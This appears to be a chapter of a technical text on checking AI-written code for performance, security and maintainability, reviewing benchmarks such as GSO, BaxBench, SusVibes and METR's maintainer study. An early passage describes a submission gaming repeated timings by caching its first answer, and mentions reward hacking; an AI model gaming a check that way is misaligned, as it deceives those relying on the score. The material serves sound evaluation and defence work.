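Performance checks need to measure memory as well as time. Peak memory is the most memory a program uses at any moment, and it determines whether the program fits in the machine's memory. `unique_set` is faster than `unique` but uses more memory, because it keeps a set as well as a list. A check that measures only time will always rate `unique_set` as better.

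A submission can distort repeated timings by storing its first answer and returning the stored copy whenever it gets the same list again. Over 30 timed runs, the first might take 100 seconds and the others almost nothing, for a mean of 3.3 seconds and a median near zero. Starting a new process for each run prevents this if the submission can't save the answer to disk. Using a different list each time also works. Storing results is a legitimate optimization if real users repeat their requests, so a rule that forbids it can reject good code. The GSO paper reports a manual check of its tasks for resistance to reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the intended work.

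### Thresholds on different machines

A threshold is only useful if the difference it is meant to detect is larger than the noise. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the developers' own patches in the three project benchmarks would pass again. They replayed each of the 740 patches 12 times, in three rounds on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors of different generations. They then applied each benchmark's original rule for selecting tasks.

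| Benchmark | Rule for the developers' patch | Tasks | Faster than the old code in all 12 replays | Met the rule in all 12 replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | Each selected test runs at least 1.2 times as fast (1.1 for tasks with few tests) | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | A gain of more than 5% that a statistical test supports | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | The time saved is more than twice the standard deviation of the new running time | 498 | 470 | 411 |

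Requiring a patch to pass 12 times out of 12 is strict, because one that is barely good enough will sometimes fail. GSO probably drops from 91 to 39 because most of its patches, though they always make the code faster, don't always do so by the required amount on every test.

SWE-Perf has a more serious problem. Its median patch reduced running time by only 0.03%, compared with 54% for GSO and 56% for SWE-fficiency, although its timings were the steadiest of the three, with a median variation of 1.41 percentage points across replays. For this comparison, Chen and colleagues used SWE-Perf's own score, which counts only gains that a statistical test supports and so will tend to be lower. Still, a median so close to zero means that many patches have no measurable effect. Chen and colleagues think a likely cause is that SWE-Perf times the projects' existing unit tests, while the other two benchmarks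 use workloads designed for measuring performance.

Shetty and colleagues describe GSO's scoring as machine-agnostic because it compares the agent's patch with an expert's. This comparison cancels out the effect of a machine that runs everything twice as fast, but not the effect of an optimization that works better on one processor than another. One of GSO's reference patches failed in the replay because it depended on particular processor instructions.

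### Combining many timings into one score

With hundreds of tasks, the scoring rule can matter as much as the timings. GSO reports the percentage of tasks on which the agent succeeds. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up on each task by the developers' speed-up to get a ratio $r_i$, and combines the $N$ ratios as a harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{\sum_i 1/\max(r_i,\ 0.001)}$$

An agent that matches the developers on all 498 tasks scores 1. An agent that matches them on 497 tasks but has a ratio of 0.001 or less on the last one scores 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33. A user who fears one disastrous slowdown may want such a rule, but the score is a poor measure of how the agent usually performs.

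Chen and colleagues collected the public results of 30 April 2026, when eight agents appeared on both leaderboards. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest GSO score of the eight, 41.18%, and came third on SWE-fficiency with 0.1553. GPT-5 was seventh on GSO with 6.86% but second on SWE-fficiency with 0.1571. On the median SWE-fficiency task, Claude Opus 4.6's patch was slightly faster than the developers', with a ratio of 1.006. Its overall score was so low because a few tasks dominated the sum in the formula. For each of the eight agents, the ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of that sum. When Chen and colleagues raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, six of the eight agents changed places. Companies have released newer models since April, so these scores are useful for comparing the rules but out of date as a measure of what agents can do.

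A fixed reference also becomes easier to beat as agents improve. Chen and colleagues examined ten agents' submissions for the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose reference patches had passed every replay. On 384 of these tasks, at least one agent matched or beat the developers. No single agent did so on that many tasks, but a benchmark will need stronger references once most of its tasks are no longer difficult.

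### Performance mutants

A performance test suite can be as weak as any other test suite. Developers can test it with performance mutants, which give the same output as the original program but use more resources. The suite kills a mutant if a performance check fails when run on it.

Cody-Kenny, O'Neill and Barrett (2016), in *Performance Localisation*, give a simple example of such a program. They put an extra loop around a sorting routine so that it runs twice. The list is already sorted after the first pass, so the second does nothing except take time. (They used mutation to find which parts of a program have most influence on its cost, not to evaluate tests.)

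Two performance mutants of `unique_set` show how this works. The first looks for each item in the list `out` instead of the set `seen`, which brings back the 5 billion comparisons. The second goes through the whole input twice.

| Check | Searches the list | Loops twice |
|---|---|---|
| The three output tests for `unique` | survives | survives |
| 100,000 ones, within one second | survives | survives |
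| 100,000 distinct numbers, within one second | killed | survives |
| 100,000 distinct numbers, at most 20% more instructions than the original | killed | killed |

Each check has a flaw that lets mutants survive. A list of ones is the wrong input, and a one-second limit is too long to catch a program that does unnecessary work but still finishes quickly.

*Identifying and Replicating Code Patterns Driving Performance Regressions in Software Systems* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2025) summarizes research on performance mutation operators for several languages. Delgado-Pérez and colleagues designed seven operators for C and C++ that make changes such as altering loops or creating more objects. Campos and colleagues report that the resulting mutants helped to evaluate and improve performance tests. Other researchers have removed stored results, or the `break` that lets a loop stop early.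 Campos and colleagues found no operators for energy use.

It is unclear how well these mutants represent the slowdowns that programmers cause in practice. Campos and colleagues have planned a study of this question. They intend to take 497 performance problems reported in Apache projects, find the change that fixed each one, and measure the code before and after the change. They will then turn the patterns they find into new mutation operators and test whether those operators slow down other programs. The results would provide some of the evidence for these mutants that Just and colleagues' study of 357 real bugs provides for ordinary ones.

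A performance mutation score also depends on deciding how much slowness matters. A mutant that adds 1% to the running time will survive almost any practical check. Counting its survival against the suite would be unreasonable if no user could notice the slowdown, but a company that runs the code on thousands of servers might care about 1%. Campos and colleagues describe the same difficulty in performance testing generally, where there is no reliable oracle for how slow is too slow.

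### Choosing the workload

Once a team has chosen the inputs, machine, reference, measurement and threshold, a program can check whether each submission passes, but the team can't derive those choices from the code. If an application calls `unique` a million times a day on lists of five items, each call makes at most ten comparisons, and building a set may take longer than the comparisons it avoids. If customers upload lists of 100,000 items, `unique_set` is clearly better. A team that tests only one of these workloads could choose the wrong version for the other.

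Chen and colleagues point out that current benchmarks often give the agent the workload or the part of the code to optimize. Engineers usually start with measurements of a running system and have to work out which operation is worth making faster. A reward suite that times one supplied workload therefore rewards speed on that workload, whether or not users would benefit.

How much the worst case matters depends on the program. An input that makes a sorting routine extremely slow may never occur in an internal report, but somebody can deliberately send it to a public website. Records of real use can help a team decide how much weight to give the worst case, but they are biased. If a feature is too slow for large files, users will have stopped uploading them.

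## Checking security

Records of normal use are a poor guide to security, because attackers look for inputs that no customer would send. Both Python functions below look up a user's number by name, and `db` is a database connection.

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

def find_user_safe(db, name):
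    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

`find_user` joins the name into the text of the query. `find_user_safe` uses a parameterised query, which sends the name separately so that the database treats it only as a value. Suppose the database contains Ana, who is number 1, and Ben, who is number 2. Both functions pass these two tests:

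```python
assert find_user(db, "Ana") == [(1,)]
assert find_user(db, "Zoe") == []
```

Neither function has a branch, so a single call covers every line. The usual mutants, such as returning `None` or changing `+` to `-`, fail the first test. Coverage and the mutation score are therefore 100% for both functions.

A third test separates them:

```python
assert find_user(db, HOSTILE) == []
```

`HOSTILE` is text that contains a quotation mark followed by a condition that is true for every row. No user has that name, so `find_user_safe` returns an empty list. In `find_user`, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database reads the rest as part of the query, so the function returns every user. Security engineers call this SQL injection.

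An ordinary name like `O'Brien` can expose the same flaw, because its apostrophe also ends the name early and crashes `find_user`. But a programmer who sees only the crash might catch the error and return an empty list. A test that searches for an O'Brien who isn't in the database would then pass, and the injection would still work.

A missing ownership check is harder to notice than the flaw in `find_user`, where a reader can point to the line that is wrong. The earlier `delete_account` lets any user delete any account, but no single line in it is wrong, and the same function would be correct in a tool for administrators.

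Coding agents leave out such checks in practice. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to write the session code for a Python web library. A session keeps a user logged in and should expire after a set time. The agent's code stored the time limit and read the session's start time, but it never checked whether the limit had passed, so sessions never expired.

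### How often working code is insecure

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests 11 language models on writing back ends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and answer requests. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 applications, such as a calculator or a message board, with each of 14 programming frameworks. The model receives a formal specification of the requests and responses. Its program must pass functional tests, and the researchers then attack it with exploits that security experts wrote for that application.

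OpenAI's o1, the best model at producing working code, passed the functional tests on about 60% of the tasks. Exploits succeeded on around half of the passing programs from each model. The prompts in these runs did not mention security.

Zhao and colleagues tested agents on existing projects instead. They built their benchmark, SusVibes, from vulnerabilities that developers had already found and fixed:

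1. They took a change in which developers had fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it.
2. They went back to the version just before the fix, and a language model deleted the vulnerable feature.
3. A model wrote a request for the missing feature, under instructions not to mention security.
4. The agent wrote the feature. Its code then had to pass the functional tests and the security tests that came with the fix.

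This produced 186 tasks from 100 Python projects. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-agent software, wrote code that passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks (106) and code that also passed the security tests on 11.8% (22). About four in five of the working solutions were therefore insecure, even though the agent received a one-line reminder to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. The requests themselves did not mention security.

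Neither benchmark estimates how often ordinary generated code is insecure. Vero and colleagues chose applications that offer something to attack, and every SusVibes task is a feature that human developers first implemented insecurely. Zhao and colleagues write that people who accept code once it passes functional tests will leave a vulnerability around 80% of the time. That figure is fair for tasks like theirs, but it probably overstates the risk for a team changing the layout of a report.

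Newer models do better on BaxBench. In Kadam's October 2026 re-evaluation, the strongest closed models wrote working and secure back ends on 56% to 59% of tasks, compared with 35% for the best model in the original study. On SusVibes, the share of tasks on which a model's code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests has barely fallen. It was 45% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 38% to 44% for the frontier models.

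Security can improve even if the gap stays similar, because the share of working solutions that are insecure also depends on how many solutions work. If an agent produces working code on 57% of tasks and the gap is 40 points, 70% of its working solutions are insecure. If it produces working code on 90% of tasks, the same gap means 44% are insecure. Kadam also cites *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which uses 150 real vulnerabilities. The best of six frontier agents wrote working and secure code for 25.1% of the benchmark's 450 tasks.

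### Static analysers

A static analyser examines code without running it. Bandit, an analyser for Python, looks mainly for risky patterns. CodeQL, which supports several languages, can also follow a value from where a user supplies it to where the program uses it. Both methods suit `find_user`, since the code visibly puts the user's text in a query, but not `delete_account`, because an analyser would need the rule that only owners may delete accounts, and the code doesn't contain it.

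Analysers miss most vulnerabilities in some tests. Kadam reports that when Li, Dutta and Naik ran CodeQL on 120 Java vulnerabilities that people had validated by hand, it detected 27 of them (22.5%). A rough calculation shows how little a clean report is worth at that rate. Suppose half of a set of programs are vulnerable, as in BaxBench, and the analyser never raises a false alarm. Among the programs with a clean report, the vulnerable share is

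$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.775}{0.5 \times 0.775 + 0.5} \approx 0.44$$

The clean report lowers the risk only from 50% to 44%. This is just an illustration, since the two rates come from different languages and programs, but an analyser would need a far higher detection rate before a clean report became reassuring.

They also raise many false alarms. Kadam cites a study of C and C++ code in which a single analyser gave warnings on 52% of the changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities, and at least 76% of the warnings were irrelevant.

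Different analysers can give very different results for the same code. In one comparison of generated programs, Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of the programs and CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17%. Bandit may raise more false alarms or CodeQL may miss more vulnerabilities, so these figures alone can't establish which analyser is more accurate. A figure for insecure code is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which analyser produced it.

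This affects many of the older figures. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies. In the first, which used scenarios chosen for their high risk, about 40% of 1,689 programs from GitHub Copilot contained patterns considered vulnerable. The second found weaknesses in 27.3% of generated code. Neither figure is limited to programs that pass functional tests, so it would be a mistake to compare them with BaxBench's figure of one half to look for a trend.

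Analysers still examine code that no test runs, direct the developer to a particular line, and need few resources to run on every submission. A team can use them to find places worth inspecting, but shouldn't accept a program just because an analyser found nothing.

### Exploit tests

An exploit test attacks the running program and checks whether the attack works. Vero and colleagues chose exploits over analysers partly because a successful exploit proves that a program is insecure. However, a program that resists every exploit tried may still be open to an attack that nobody tested, so the measured share of secure programs is an upper limit on the true share.

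The `HOSTILE` test, for example, attacks one query, so it would not detect the same mistake in another query, or a stranger deleting an account. Benchmarks have the same limitation on a larger scale. BaxBench covers 13 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue, with an average of 3.3 types per application. A SusVibes task has, on average, 66.9 functional tests and only 3.5 security tests.

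Vero and colleagues started with a list of suspected attacks, then studied sample programs by people and by GPT-4o to widen the coverage. They also ran a commercial analyser on the samples to look for attacks they had not considered. This is a sensible use of an analyser, because a person judges each warning and turns the useful ones into tests that can show the vulnerability is real.

Some weaknesses take more than one request to detect. One SusVibes task was to write the password-checking function in Django, a web framework. When an account had no usable password, the agent's version skipped the usual slow calculation and returned immediately. An attacker could compare response times to find out which usernames exist. The requirement this breaks is a hyperproperty, like the one for the earlier password comparison.

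Exploit tests can also reject secure code. A test that developers wrote for their own fix might check that the program calls a particular helper function, and an equally secure solution that doesn't call it would fail. Zhao and colleagues asked five software engineering experts to look for this problem in the tests of 200 candidate tasks. The experts judged that 6.5% of the security tests were tied to the original fix. Another 44.0% checked the right property but might reject some unusual secure solutions. The experts then revised the tests, and 186 tasks remained. A team that reuses tests from its own past fixes as a reward suite will probably need to revise them too, since the experts found possible problems in about half of these tests.

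### Review by people and models

A reviewer who knows what the software is for can notice a missing ownership check without needing a rule or a prepared attack. It is less clear how reliably reviewers do this, because the best recent evidence on generated code is indirect.

Programmers appear to be poor judges of their own code's security. Kadam cites a user study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. The 100 projects in SusVibes include Django and other widely used software, and the vulnerabilities also got past whatever review those projects had at the time.

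Zhao and colleagues tested a related skill in models. Before writing any code, Claude 4 Sonnet had to select the CWE types most relevant to its task from a list of the 79 in the benchmark. It selected 7.2 types on average, while a task has only 1.1 real ones. Its selections included 67% of the real weaknesses when its solution turned out working and secure, and 56% when the solution worked but was insecure. A random choice of seven types would find about 9%, so the model clearly recognised many of the risks, but roughly nine in ten of its selections were wrong.

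The 56% is the more worrying figure, because in these cases the model had often named the right weakness before writing code that contained it. But this experiment measures prediction from a task description. A model that reads finished code has more information and may do better.

A reviewing model should also improve the code more than other uses of the same number of model calls. Kadam allowed four calls per task and compared several ways to use them. One method added a reviewing agent. Another generated four programs and kept the one that came first in an automatic ranking based largely on analysers. On at least seven of the nine models in the extended comparison, the second method produced working and secure code more often on CWEval, a benchmark of short tasks with tests for both function and security. This is a reason to measure what a reviewer adds before relying on it. It doesn't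 show that the reviewer missed vulnerabilities, since the writing model may have failed to act on its comments.

### Scoring security together with function

If a team scores security separately from whether the program works, an agent can raise its security score by leaving out the risky feature, since a program that does nothing resists every attack. Separate percentages also don't show how many programs are both working and secure. If 60% of an agent's programs work and 70% resist the exploits, the share that does both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

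Joint scores count a program only if it meets both requirements. BaxBench's sec_pass@k and CWEval's func-sec@k are both scores of this kind. Suppose a model writes $n$ programs for a task, of which $c$ both work and resist the attacks. The probability that $k$ of the programs, picked at random, include at least one of those $c$ is

$$\text{func-sec@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that all $k$ picks come from the other $n-c$ programs. With ten programs, of which six work and three of those six are also secure, func-sec@1 is 30%, and the ordinary functional score, pass@1, is 60%. For $k = 5$, func-sec@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%, but this score is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five programs are secure. For a user who takes the first program that passes the functional tests, the relevant score is func-sec@1.

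Security measures that ignore whether code works can make a technique look much better than it is. Kadam compared 29 techniques for making generated code more secure with a baseline that generates about four programs and keeps the top-ranked one. On CyberSecEval, which counts insecure code with a rule-based detector, 23 of the techniques had fewer detections than the baseline. On CWEval, only 6 had a higher func-sec@1, a score that counts code only if it is both functional and secure. These counts compare point estimates, and many of the differences are small, but the gap between 23 and 6 is hard to explain by chance. Kadam also cites Dai, Xu and Tao, who found that many such techniques cut the original model's joint score for function and security by more than half.

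Functional correctness falls even when the agent only receives advice. Zhao and colleagues tried two additions to the one-line reminder, again with Claude 4 Sonnet and SWE-agent.

| Advice to the agent | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| The agent first selects likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
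| The researchers name the actual weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

When the agent was told the actual weakness, it produced working and secure code on only six more of the 186 tasks. When it selected the weaknesses itself, a larger share of its working code was secure, but less of its code worked. Some solutions that had been correct and secure stopped working, possibly because the agent focused on security and neglected other requirements.

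BaxBench shows the same trade-off. Telling the models exactly which vulnerabilities to avoid gave the highest joint scores but generally reduced the number of working programs. A general security reminder helped the three reasoning models that Vero and colleagues tested, but not the others. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports a similar effect in training. A version of its model trained with security hints wrote secure code more often but passed fewer functional tests on both benchmarks.

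Part of the difficulty may be that secure programs contain more code. In BaxBench, working programs that resisted the exploits were on average 5.9% longer than working programs that did not. The difference was 15.1% for the calculator, where the shortest solution is to run the user's text as code. This is dangerous, and a safe version has to check the text first.

A joint score doesn't show whether a change came from function or from security, so Zhao and colleagues also compared the four models on the tasks that all four had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with 30.4% of its solutions secure, and Claude 4 Sonnet came last with 18.3%, although Claude had a higher joint score than Gemini in most settings. This comparison covers few tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 of the 186 in any agent framework. Reporting the functional score alongside the joint score gives most of the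 same information without excluding tasks.

### Mutants with a defence removed

Ordinary mutation operators are unlikely to turn `find_user_safe` into `find_user`. Loise and colleagues (2017) proposed security-aware operators, which remove or weaken a defence in the program. A team can use the resulting mutants to test whether its security checks would detect the change.

The table below uses two such mutants. The first replaces the parameterised query with the joined one. The second removes the ownership check from a correct `delete_account`.

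| Check | Joined query | No ownership check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | survives | survives |
| Analyser rule against joined queries | killed | survives |
| Test with the `HOSTILE` name | killed | survives |
| Test in which a stranger tries to delete an account | survives | killed |

A team that ran only the first three checks would see the second mutant survive and know which test to add. But a mutation operator can't remove an ownership check that the programmer forgot to write, which is the usual difficulty with faults of omission. Security mutants are therefore most useful on a trusted reference solution, or on a finished program whose defences a later change might break.

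Meta's tool ACH generates faults from an engineer's written description of a privacy concern, then generates tests that catch them. The concern can be specific to one product, whereas a fixed mutation operator covers only a general pattern. An engineer still has to read the tests, because a test can catch a fault through a change in the output that is unrelated to the privacy concern.

Past vulnerabilities are another source of mutants. SusVibes in effect uses the version before each fix as a mutant of the version after it. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the fixed version passed all the tests and the vulnerable version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests. These faults are realistic because developers made them, but they are scarce. The researchers began with about 20,000 records of fixed vulnerabilities, of which about 2,000 were in Python projects. About 450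 of those used a recent enough version of Python and came with changes to the tests, and 200 of these passed the checks that the code and its tests ran properly.

All of these methods depend on a person to name the class of fault, whether by designing the operator, describing the privacy concern or discovering the original vulnerability. Public catalogues help with the common classes, and 9 of the 13 weakness types in BaxBench are on a 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. A team can use a catalogue as a reminder to check who is allowed to delete an account, but only the team knows whether a manager may delete an employee's account.

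## Checking readability and maintainability

Readability is how easily a person can understand code, and maintainability is how easily someone can change it later. A programmer has to understand code before changing it, so readable code is usually maintainable too, but not always. Suppose a project contains six identical copies of `unique`, each easy to read. If the team then decides that `Ana` and `ana` should count as the same item, somebody has to find and edit all six copies, and any copy they miss becomes a bug.

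Practitioners seem to worry about readability and maintainability more than any other qualities of generated code. These were the main concerns in two workshops that Sun and colleagues held with 15 people from seven organisations. Participants at one company worried most about large codebases with parts that were 10 to 15 years old. Researchers have focused more on security. Of the 109 papers that Sun and colleagues reviewed, 33.6% dealt with security, 17.2% with maintainability and 12.9% with readability.

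The workshops are weak evidence for a ranking. The participants talked freely and didn't vote, three of the 15 co-wrote the paper, and each session opened with the researchers presenting their own review. Participants also said that maintainability is hard to measure, which may partly explain why fewer papers study it.

### Objections from maintainers

The people who maintain a project can judge directly whether a change is good enough for it. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that agents using five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. All but 31 of the patches had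 passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. On this scale, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below test pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

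Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and about 23% were good enough to merge. So the maintainers accepted around four in ten of the agents' passing patches, compared with seven in ten of the human ones. METR says that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged even after the adjustment. These averages put that share slightly lower, at 42%.

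The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human patches, and the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%. Dividing by METR's figure of 0.68 turns a model's raw merge rate of 34% into a score of 50%, but dividing by 0.55 would give 62% and dividing by 0.80 would give 43%.

The gap includes patches rejected for functional failures, so it also doesn't measure the share of code that is hard to maintain. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue, and others broke something else in the project. Better output tests could have caught both kinds of failure. Maintainers rejected other patches for code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. A patch with a bug and bad style appears only under its main reason, so the categories may understate how often the maintainers disliked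 the code.

Stronger tests would probably close part of the gap. PROBE's new tests lowered the leading agents' scores on this benchmark by at most 9 points, much less than either of METR's figures. But PROBE tested different agents and must have missed some faults, so quality does not explain all of the remaining gap.

The reasons for rejection changed as the models improved. Claude 4 Opus had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer of its patches failed the tests and more failed only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

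The study has several limitations:

- The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would read the reviewer's comments and revise the patch. METR says for this reason that its results do not show a fundamental limit on what agents can do.
- The maintainers had no continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on every proposed change. A formatter might have removed some of their objections.
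- METR deleted stray debugging files from the patches and told the maintainers not to ask for tests. Both choices favoured the agents.
- The newest model was from late 2025. By September 2026, according to Kadam, the leading system passed the tests on 97% of the benchmark's tasks, and METR's figures can't tell us how many of those patches a maintainer would merge.

METR also found that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are too uncertain to tell whether the gap will widen.

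### What structural metrics compute

A maintainer's time is expensive, so many teams use metrics that a program can calculate from the source code. Cyclomatic complexity counts the linearly independent paths through a function. In practice, this is one plus the number of decision points, such as conditionals, loops and exception handlers (*Breakpoint*, 2025). `unique` has one loop and one `if`, so its complexity is 3.

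Halstead volume measures how much code there is to take in. If a piece of code contains $N$ operators and operands in total, of which $\eta$ are distinct, its volume is

$$V = N \log_2 \eta$$

For example, `total = price * quantity` has two operators and three operands, all distinct, so its volume is 5 × log₂ 5, or 11.6. If the line appears twice, $N$ doubles, $\eta$ stays the same and the volume is 23.2.

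The Maintainability Index combines these two metrics with the number of lines, $L$, and in some versions the percentage of comments. A common version without comments, where $M$ is cyclomatic complexity, is

$$\text{MI} = 171 - 5.2 \ln V - 0.23\,M - 16.2 \ln L$$

Higher scores are supposed to mean code that is easier to maintain. Doubling both the volume and the number of lines lowers the score by 21.4 × ln 2, or 14.8 points. Each extra decision point lowers it by 0.23, apart from its effect on length. It would take about 64 extra decision points to lower the score as much as the doubling does, so the index mostly measures size.

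Linters, such as Pylint for Python, check code against rules on things like line length, naming and likely errors. Clone detectors search for repeated blocks of code, possibly with small changes.

All of these tools analyse the form of the code and know very little about its meaning. Here is `unique` with different variable names:

```python
def unique(xs):
    customers = []
    for invoice in xs:
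        if invoice not in customers:
            customers.append(invoice)
    return customers
```

The function's complexity, volume, length and maintainability index are the same as before. The names follow Python's conventions, so a linter would not flag them. But a reader will wonder why the function puts invoices in a list of customers.

### Whether the metrics predict anything

Longer code has more branches and more room for bugs, so a metric can correlate with bugs merely because it rises with length. Researchers account for this with a partial correlation, which measures the association left after removing the effect of size. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes two classic studies that used this method. El Emam and colleagues controlled for size and found that most of the metrics in a well-known set for object-oriented programs were no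 longer associated with faults. Subramanyam and Krishnan found the same for a metric that adds up the complexity of a class's methods.

The evidence from generated code is similar. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares human-written and generated code, and attributes much of the raw association between structural metrics and defects to the amount of code. After adjustment for size, no metric had a rank correlation with the number of vulnerabilities above 0.21 in absolute value. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in ranks.

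Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022) argue that code metrics can be reliable if a model accounts for method size and the particular sign of maintenance it is meant to predict. They disagree with researchers who conclude that size is the only metric worth using, and they advise against trying to build one general model. Some metrics may also be better than others. According to *QUPER-MAn* (2025), CodeHealth, a commercial metric, did better than the Maintainability Index on programs that people had rated for maintainability. Before using a metric, a team should therefore check it against the history of its own code.

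Researchers can directly measure how much effort code takes to read. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) summarises several such studies. In one, Peitek and colleagues recorded programmers' brain activity and found no correlation between cyclomatic complexity and demand in any brain area. The number of lines and Halstead's metrics had a medium correlation with mental load. In another study, difficult algorithms took more mental effort even when they scored low on the metrics because they consisted of simple constructs. Combining several metrics predicted understanding slightly better than using one.

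A high test score is equally weak evidence of how well a program is structured. *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.075 between correctness and an overall quality score in 340 results on C# tasks. Correctness was one of that score's five components, which should have raised the correlation. In *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026), programs that passed the tests were longer on average than programs that failed. A reward that penalises length could therefore favour incorrect programs unless only programs that pass the tests can earn it.

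### Asking for another change

A more direct way to check maintainability is to have someone change the code and see how well it goes. *MaintainCoder* (2025) presents a simple version of this check, called MaintainBench. A system writes a program for a task, the researchers change the requirements in four ways, and a fixed model such as GPT-4o-mini modifies the program to meet each new version. The researchers record how often the result is correct and how much of the code had to change. Since the same model makes all the modifications, differences in the results should come from the original programs. But if a program is short, the model can ignore it and write a new one, and then the pass rate doesn't measure how maintainable the original was.

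Large projects make this shortcut impractical. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, used 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks of real projects. Their method, CodeThread, has three steps:

1. The researchers empty the functions that the task concerns, and an agent writes them again from a description.
2. They keep the agent's version if it passes the project's existing tests and doesn't already resolve the benchmark's issue.
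3. The agent then tries to resolve the issue twice, starting once from its own version and once from the original human version.

In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent resolved fewer issues when it started from agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Averaged over the four models, the drop was 8.2 points for refactoring tasks and 4.1 for bug fixes. This is good evidence that two programs can pass the same tests and still differ in how easily an agent can build on them. Patel and colleagues did not test human programmers, who may struggle with different things.

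The structural metrics did not explain the drop. The researchers analysed the cases in which only one version led to success, comparing the original human-written functions with the agent-written ones on cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume, number of statements and cognitive complexity, which adds a penalty for nesting. None of the four differences predicted which version would lead to success.

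The clearest sign in the code that only the human version would succeed was a change in how the agent's version checked inputs or handled errors. Such a change multiplied the odds of that outcome by 1.83 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, the human version might raise an error where the agent's version silently used `None`. The existing tests had missed this difference in behavior, so some of what looks like poor maintainability here is a functional difference that a better output test could have detected.

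### Many changes in a row

Poor design may not cause trouble after a single change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend their own programs through three to eight versions, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new specification and its earlier code, but not the tests or its earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches that match the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that has built assumptions about Python into the whole program has to rewrite much of it.

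The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints, and none of the 15 models passed every checkpoint in any problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Without the tests from earlier checkpoints, its score was 28.1%, so at many checkpoints it built the new feature correctly, but the program failed an older test.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured what happened to the code. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. To calculate it, they give each function $f$ a mass,

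$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

where CC is cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of source lines. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 12 and 36 lines, and six functions with complexity 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × 6 = 72, and the small ones have 3 × 4 = 12 each, which also adds up to 72. Erosion is 50%.

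Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The researchers calculated the same metrics for the histories of 473 open-source Python projects, where erosion rose in 53%. Erosion averaged 0.68 and verbosity 0.44 in the agents' programs, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in the projects. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding options to a program's main function until the function grew from 38 lines to 240.

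The comparison with human projects is inexact because a checkpoint always adds a substantial feature, while a commit in a real project may change one line. Part of the difference in growth per step therefore comes from the size of the steps. The metric also has a sharp cutoff. If someone splits the large function in the example into two with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion falls from 50% to zero, even if the two halves don't make sense separately.

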